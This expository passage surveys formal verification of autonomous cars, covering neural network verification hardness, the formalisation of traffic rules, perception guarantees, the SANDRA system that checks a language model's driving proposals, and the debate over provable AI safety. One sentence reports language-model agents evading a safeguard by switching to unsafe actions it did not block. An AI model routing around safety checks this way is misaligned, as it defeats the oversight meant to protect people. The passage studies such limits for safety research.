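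Verification is easier when a network has few inputs. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, note that a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n units has on the order of n^(hd) regions in which it follows a single linear formula. For an ACAS Xu network, with five inputs and six layers of 50 units, that is about 10⁵¹ regions, far fewer than the 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of active and inactive units but still too many to list. They also show that the number of inputs has to remain in the exponent, under a standard assumption that nobody has refuted. Estimating the largest output to within any fixed factor is NP-hard too, so accepting an approximate answer does not remove the difficulty.

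### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Knowing that a problem is NP-complete is not enough to work out how long its hardest cases take to solve. Researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis for more precise estimates. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above 0. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm that beats this limit. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, and both companies produced machine-checkable proofs.

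The improvement is tiny at any realistic size. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the theorist Lance Fortnow, the exponent in OpenAI's result is at most a constant times

n × (log log n) / √(log n)

Ignoring the constant and using logarithms to base 2, the factor after n is 0.97 for a million variables. It falls to 0.31 only when n is 2¹⁰²⁴, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked through the algorithm's settings and found that it tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The algorithm will not make any vehicle check faster, and Fortnow expects that no version of it will ever beat the solvers already in use, according to Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026).

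The refutation matters more for claims that existing algorithms are close to the best possible. Froese and colleagues concluded that, under the hypothesis, listing a network's linear regions was essentially optimal. *Fine-Grained Complexity of Safety Verification* (2018) relied on such assumptions to call its algorithms for checking concurrent programs optimal. The work on bounded context switching used the hypothesis to separate running times of 2ᵏ from those of kᵏ, where k measures some part of the problem. For k = 10, these are about a thousand and ten billion. The lower bounds may still be true, but the hypothesis no longer supports them, so faster algorithms are again worth looking for.

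| Claim | Unproved assumption | After October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm can check every controller with unlimited memory | none | stands |
| No algorithm can check every timed automaton with a stopwatch | none | stands |
| Removing variables from real arithmetic can take doubly exponential time | none | stands |
| No polynomial-time algorithm can check every ReLU network | P ≠ NP | still open |
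| Listing a network's linear regions is essentially optimal | Exponential Time Hypothesis | unsupported |

P ≠ NP is the conjecture that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithms. The new 3-SAT algorithm does not come close to settling it, and it does not speed up every NP problem. Fortnow gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, where the algorithm does not help because translating the problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The same is probably true of neural networks, since a translation would have to represent their arithmetic digit by digit. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would concern only the hardest cases. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) points out that solvers could still work well on the problems people need to solve.

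## Rules, surroundings and sensor images that models leave out

Even with unlimited computing power, a program could check a car for the open road only after people had written the traffic rules as formulas, described what the surroundings may do, and connected the camera's images to positions on the road. If they get any of these wrong, the check still finishes, but its result applies to a different rule or street from the one intended.

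### Two readings of a safe following distance

Under German law, drivers must generally keep far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SANDRA*, write this rule in temporal logic as

always (another vehicle is ahead → the car keeps a safe distance)

The formula makes clear when the rule applies, but the vague part is still there, in the words "safe distance". Lin and colleagues define the distance by a calculation. In the notation of the highway proof, where v and w are the speeds of the rear and front cars and b and B their braking rates, the gap must exceed

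v²/(2b) − w²/(2B) + vt

where t is the reaction time. Germany also has a rule of thumb, which is to keep a distance in metres of half the speedometer reading. Lin and colleagues set t to 0.4 seconds and b to 6 m/s². If the front car can brake at 8 m/s², the two readings require:

| Situation | Braking formula | Half the speedometer reading |
|---|---|---|
| Both cars at 100 km/h | 27 m | 50 m |
| Rear car at 130 km/h, front car at 80 km/h | 92 m | 65 m |

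In the first situation, a car that follows at 40 metres obeys the braking formula but breaks the rule of thumb. In the second, a car 80 metres behind obeys the rule of thumb but breaks the formula. Both readings are precise, so a model checker would accept either as the property to check.

Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues (2023) met this difficulty when they formalised part of the German road traffic act in *Towards a Congruent Interpretation of Traffic Rules for Automated Driving*. They call it the congruence problem, because the rule in the system must mean the same as the rule in the law. No tool can detect a mismatch from the formula alone. According to *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, one group that formalised German motorway rules therefore relied on court decisions and worked with legal experts. Another group analysed hundreds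 of recorded lane changes to determine how far a car can drift sideways before it interferes with others. A third allowed cars to exceed the speed limit by 5%, to match police enforcement.

Exceptions make the rules vague again. A car must not cross a solid line, but one formal system allows it to cross one to pass a stalled vehicle "if done with caution", so someone must then define "caution" precisely.

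### How much of the traffic code exists as formulas

*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) presented the first valid and consistent set of formal traffic rules for any type of road, in this case dual carriageways. Other researchers have since covered motorways and urban intersections with traffic lights. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications* still describes formalizing the full traffic code of a single jurisdiction as daunting, partly because laws change.

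Writing down a driving rule is also easier than verifying that a vehicle obeys it. In *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving* (2023), Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues found 20 papers that expressed driving rules in temporal logic. But every verification study they reviewed checked only safety properties, such as avoiding collisions or staying in the lane. Methods for verifying more complicated rules were at an early stage.

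Rules can also conflict. Several research groups rank them, so that a car may cross a line to avoid hitting someone. Mehdipour and colleagues point out that a ranking is hard to apply when the car's perception is uncertain. Suppose that keeping clear of pedestrians ranks above keeping clear of parked vehicles, but the car recognises parked vehicles more reliably. If it has to pass close to one or the other, the ranking alone does not determine how much weight to give an uncertain detection of a pedestrian.

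Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications*, designed a logic for highway driving that treats the road as a grid of cells. The operators "front", "back", "left" and "right" each shift the point of view by one cell, and names mark the cells that particular vehicles occupy. The statement that another car always stays two cells ahead becomes

always (at our car: front front other car)

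The group modelled following, crossing, overtaking and platooning. They recommend their model-checking algorithms for use before driving, such as generating test cases. The grid makes the search manageable but does not determine what distance is safe. With 25-metre cells, gaps of 30 and 45 metres can both appear as "two cells ahead", but at 100 km/h the choice between the two German readings depends on such differences.

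Language models could speed up the translation. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) uses a four-stage prompt to turn traffic rules into Prolog, a programming language based on logic, but notes that no fully automated workflow yet turns legal text into a usable program. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark outside driving on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language-model translations into a formal planning language kept their meaning. Better models will probably raise these figures. Most of the faulty translations are grammatically correct, so a tool will not reject them.

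### What other road users may do

The highway proof assumed that the car in front stays in its lane. Mehdipour and colleagues describe what can happen if it does not. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second is 86 metres behind another travelling at 25. With braking of 5 m/s² and one second between decisions, the highway rule lets the rear car coast. The front car then swerves around a stationary vehicle that the rear car could not see. The rear car has roughly 90 metres left but needs 120 to stop, 30 during the one-second delay and 90 while braking. To rule out such a collision, either the verifier has to assume that an obstacle may stand in every hidden stretch of road, or the car has to detect vehicles further ahead.

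A model that contains only other drivers' most likely paths leaves out drivers who do something unusual. Adding everything they could physically do makes their possible positions spread out so quickly that the car soon has no safe path left. A vehicle that may speed up or brake at 12 m/s² can be 15 metres ahead of or behind its expected position after 1.6 seconds, and 54 metres after 3 seconds. In their main simulations, Lin and colleagues looked 3 seconds ahead when they used likely paths and 1.6 seconds ahead when they used all possible ones.

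Mehdipour and colleagues conclude that nobody can verify fully autonomous driving in advance, because there are too many situations to cover. They favour checks during the drive instead.

### From camera image to position

The braking proofs take the distance to the next car as given, but a real car may have to estimate it with a neural network that reads camera images. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for proving that such a vehicle is safe as a whole. Its main example is an aircraft that taxis by camera. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, the controller steers, the aircraft moves and the camera takes the next image. The property to be proved is that the aircraft never leaves the taxiway.

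Nobody can write a formula for which pixels make up a centreline. Most of the methods therefore replace the camera, the network or both with something a verifier can handle, or else rely on simulation:

| Method | What it uses | Guarantee | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error probabilities | a table of how often the network gives each wrong answer | the probability of leaving the taxiway, with a margin of error | the test images are representative |
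| Perception contracts | a limit on how far the estimate may be from the truth | no unsafe run while the limit holds | the network keeps to the limit |
| Generated assumptions | any estimate at all, which the tool then restricts | no unsafe run while the restrictions hold | the network's outputs obey the restrictions |
| Camera geometry | a calculated image of a three-dimensional scene | no unsafe run in that scene | the scene and camera match reality |
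| Image generators | a network that turns positions into plausible images | no unsafe run for images it can produce | it can produce every image that matters |
| Simulation | many random scenes in a detailed simulator | a statistical estimate, or a warning during the drive | the simulated scenes resemble real ones |

Engineers estimate error probabilities by running the network on labelled images. Suppose the network is given 1,000 images taken near the left edge of the taxiway and places the aircraft on the right in 10 of them. The estimated error rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. A probabilistic model checker can use these figures to calculate the risk for a whole taxi run. The interval accounts for the limited number of images, but not for weather that none of them show.

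The method can also underestimate the probability of consecutive errors. If errors are independent, three in a row have a probability of one in a million, but a shadow that causes an error in one image will probably still be there in the next two. Mitra and colleagues note that many methods treat each image separately and leave sequences for future work.

A perception contract limits the error in what a network estimates from images, so that engineers can reason about the car separately from testing the network. If a car has 0.67 metres to spare on each side of its lane, engineers might prove that it stays in the lane as long as its estimated position is never more than 0.2 metres wrong. This proof involves no pixels, so the methods for hybrid systems apply. The engineers then test on labelled images whether the network's error stays within 0.2 metres. They can't prove that it does, because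 the contract compares the estimate with the true position, which the image does not contain. For the same reason, a monitor on the car cannot check the contract directly.

One group used such contracts to find safe conditions for an automated landing system. They started with a wide range of light levels and sun angles and narrowed it until the contract passed both the proof and the comparison with data. This seems the most useful method in practice because it gives the operator a limit to observe, such as not landing when the sun is low.

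Geometric models calculate what the camera would see, so they don't need labelled images, but the calculation is slow. One tool took about an hour for a road scene with 800 triangle edges, far fewer than a real street would need, although a later version handles larger scenes. With image generators, the verifier can vary only a few numbers, much as the fog tests of steering networks reduced the weather to one number. Simulation works better than either approach for realistic systems. Researchers have used the scenario language Scenic and its companion tool VerifAI to evaluate a full-size autonomous car in simulation and on the road.

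Guarantees based on recorded data hold only while the vehicle stays in conditions like those in the data. Manufacturers also retrain their networks as new data arrive, and Mitra and colleagues call it an open question how to carry a proof over to the new network.

### A driver that answers in words

In the highway studies, the networks chose from a handful of fixed actions, so a shield could test each one. A language model can produce any instruction that can be put into words. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ strings of 20 words, and even the sensible ones are too many to list. The instructions also have no fixed meaning in metres and seconds. "Ease off and let the van in" doesn't specify how hard to brake, for how long or for which van, so a model checker cannot determine which states can follow.

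Blocking bad proposals one at a time may not be enough either. Dantas and colleagues cite a study of language-model agents that carry out transactions with software tools. A safeguard blocked 94% of the unsafe actions, but the agents switched to unsafe routes that it did not block, so in most settings they completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely.

Lin and colleagues close off such routes in SANDRA by restricting the language model to 12 combinations of actions. Each combines one of four speed choices with one of three lane choices, and each choice has a definition in temporal logic:

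| Action | Meaning over the next few seconds |
|---|---|
| Keep | acceleration always between −0.2 and 0.2 m/s² |
| Accelerate | acceleration always above 0.2 m/s² |
| Decelerate | acceleration always below −0.2 m/s² |
| Stop | the car comes to a standstill and stays there |
| Follow lane | the car always stays in its present lane |
| Left lane or right lane | the car reaches the neighbouring lane and stays there |

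The language model receives a written description of the traffic and ranks its three best combinations of actions. SANDRA then checks them in order by reachability analysis, which calculates every position and speed the car could have at each moment while carrying out the actions and avoiding other vehicles. If at any moment no possible position and speed remain, the combination is impossible and SANDRA tries the next one.

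Take a car at 10 metres per second, 25 metres from a stationary obstacle, that can accelerate or brake at up to 6 m/s². The check looks 2.5 seconds ahead:

| Action | Distance covered, ignoring the obstacle | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | more than 25.6 m | rejected |
| Keep | 24.4 to 25.6 m | accepted, because the car may still be just short of the obstacle |
| Decelerate | 8.3 to 24.4 m | accepted |

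The check accepts "keep", although the car would then be at most 0.6 metres from the obstacle, moving at about 9.5 metres per second, and could no longer stop before hitting it. Lin and colleagues guard against this with a fail-safe plan that SANDRA calculates at the same time. The plan must end in a state that stays safe indefinitely, such as driving under a cruise controller already proved correct.

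The fail-safe plan is also needed because SANDRA calculates a set slightly larger than the true one, which is generally infeasible to compute exactly. An empty set therefore proves that an action is impossible, but a non-empty set may contain no path that the car can drive. A separate planner has to search the set for a drivable path.

### What SANDRA achieved and what it cost

In one test based on a German city street, a car approached traffic lights at 7.7 metres per second with the command "drive faster". OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o first proposed accelerating into the right lane. This failed because another vehicle would be in the way, leaving the car with no reachable states without a collision after 2.4 seconds. The second proposal, to change lane at the same speed, also failed. The third, to slow down in the same lane, passed the collision check but failed when Lin and colleagues added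 three German traffic rules. The car could not restore a safe distance without braking abruptly, which another rule forbids. The fail-safe plan then stopped the car.

The team also tried 800 recorded urban situations. On average, at least one of GPT-4o's three proposals was safe in 99.8% of them. This result is easier to achieve than it may seem, because the team judged safety against what the other drivers did, not everything they might have done. The team also left out the traffic rules, since many of the recorded drivers broke them.

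The harder test took place in highway-env, the simulator from the highway study, where the team increased the braking of the "slower" command so that it could serve as the fail-safe action. They compared SANDRA with DiLu, an earlier language-model driver without a formal check. There were three levels of traffic, with 30 runs of each:

| System | Runs without a collision | Average distance | Time steps under fail-safe control |
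|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93%, 53%, 77% | 95 to 117 m | none |
| SANDRA, likely paths | 83%, 73%, 83% | 94 to 114 m | 7% |
| SANDRA, likely paths and traffic rules | 100%, 97%, 100% | 68 to 84 m | 25 to 26% |
| SANDRA, all possible paths | 100%, 100%, 100% | 86 to 114 m | 4 to 8% |
| SANDRA, all possible paths and traffic rules | 100%, 100%, 100% | 70 to 86 m | 26 to 27% |

Checking against likely paths alone did worse than DiLu in the lightest traffic. Allowing for every possible path eliminated the collisions and reduced the distance travelled only slightly. But each run lasted only 6 seconds, and 90 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of about 3% per run.

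The traffic rules reduced the distance by a further 16% to 25% when SANDRA allowed for all possible paths. Most runs began with the car too close to the one ahead, so it had to brake hard at first. A better starting position would make the reduction smaller. Even when the check included the rules, the car obeyed all three for only about 20 of the 30 time steps in each run.

GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds per decision on average, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 167 metres. A small model on a desktop computer took 0.67 seconds, or 20 metres. The safety check took 0.033 seconds. Checking all 12 combinations without a language model took longer than checking three, but less time than the language models took to answer. With only 12 combinations, the check can find the safe actions by itself, so the language model is useful only for choosing a sensible one among them. The language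 model would be more useful with a longer list, but the list would also take longer to check.

### The argument over provable safety

Some researchers hope to protect people from dangerous AI with mathematical proofs, and people debating this idea have used cars as a test case. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay by Andrew Dickson, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Dickson compares this with the software that landed NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers verified that bugs in the software would not cause it to fail, but about 80% of the risk in Mars missions comes from other causes. Dickson also notes that autonomous cars still come with no proof that they will not crash, despite huge investment.

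Steve Omohundro, who has argued for provable safety alongside the physicist Max Tegmark, replied that engineers can design systems to be verifiable instead of having to verify whatever system they are given, and that this also avoids the halting problem. He added that we understand physics well enough for engineers to build reliable models of everyday machines.

In *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, David Manheim argues that engineers could prove that a car will not cause an accident if certain assumptions hold, though they cannot prove that it will never have one. Manheim would combine verified basic software, sensors with known failure rates and the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Simple, verified code would stop a neural network from breaking those rules.

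The case of a child stepping out from behind a parked van tests all three positions. Suppose the car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, brakes at 5 m/s² and must stop half a metre short of the child. At 6.5 metres per second, or 23 km/h, it needs 7.5 metres to stop. We can therefore prove that the car will not hit a child who steps out at least 8 metres ahead and then stands still.

Dickson is right that this theorem does not prove that the street is safe. On a wet road with braking of 3 m/s², the car needs 10.3 metres to stop and hits the child. On a dry road, it also hits a child who steps out 3 metres ahead. But the theorem is useful because it reduces the vague question of safety to a few quantities that engineers can measure or limit.

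Omohundro's proposal would place a small verified program, much like a ModelPlex monitor, between the driving software and the pedals, with a limit of 23 km/h beside parked vans. Lowering the limit to 11 km/h could also cover the child at 3 metres, but no limit covers every child unless the car stops. The program also needs information about whether a van is there and how wet the road is, which can't be derived from the laws of physics. One commenter on Manheim's essay expects that such a program will either restrict the car too much for it to drive well or fail to guarantee safety. The highway tests suggest that this depends on the rule, since one enforcer almost stopped the car, while a shield based on the braking proof did not hinder it in ordinary traffic.

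By Manheim's standard, a car that hits the child at 3 metres may still have driven safely, if it kept to a reasonable speed and braked at once. Human drivers are judged in a similar way. The hard part is deciding in advance what is reasonable. Commenters objected that the rules assume pedestrians behave in ways that real people do not, and that it is often unclear who caused an accident. If the car slides on ice, for example, the city may be at fault for not salting the road. Manheim replied that the rules do require extra caution on residential streets, and that ordinary safety engineering should deal with slippery roads.

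The computer scientist Tom Dietterich raised the more basic objection that the car has to recognise when it is seeing something new, such as a child on an unfamiliar kind of scooter, and that no method can guarantee it will. He suggested speaking of "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring progress by how far researchers can reduce the assumptions. Manheim agreed and changed the essay's title.

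With the assumptions stated, much of the disagreement becomes a question of how well each one can be supported. For the child and the van they are:

| Assumption | How someone could support it |
|---|---|
| The car brakes at 5 m/s² or more | brake tests, and a lower speed limit on wet roads |
| It responds within 0.5 seconds | timing analysis of the software |
| Its camera detects the child at once | tests on many images, which cannot cover everything new |
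| The child is at least 8 metres ahead | accident records can show how often this is false, but cannot make it true |

Engineers can support the first two well and the third only in part. The last is mainly a decision about how much risk to accept so that cars can drive faster than walking pace, and legislators are better placed than engineers to make it.
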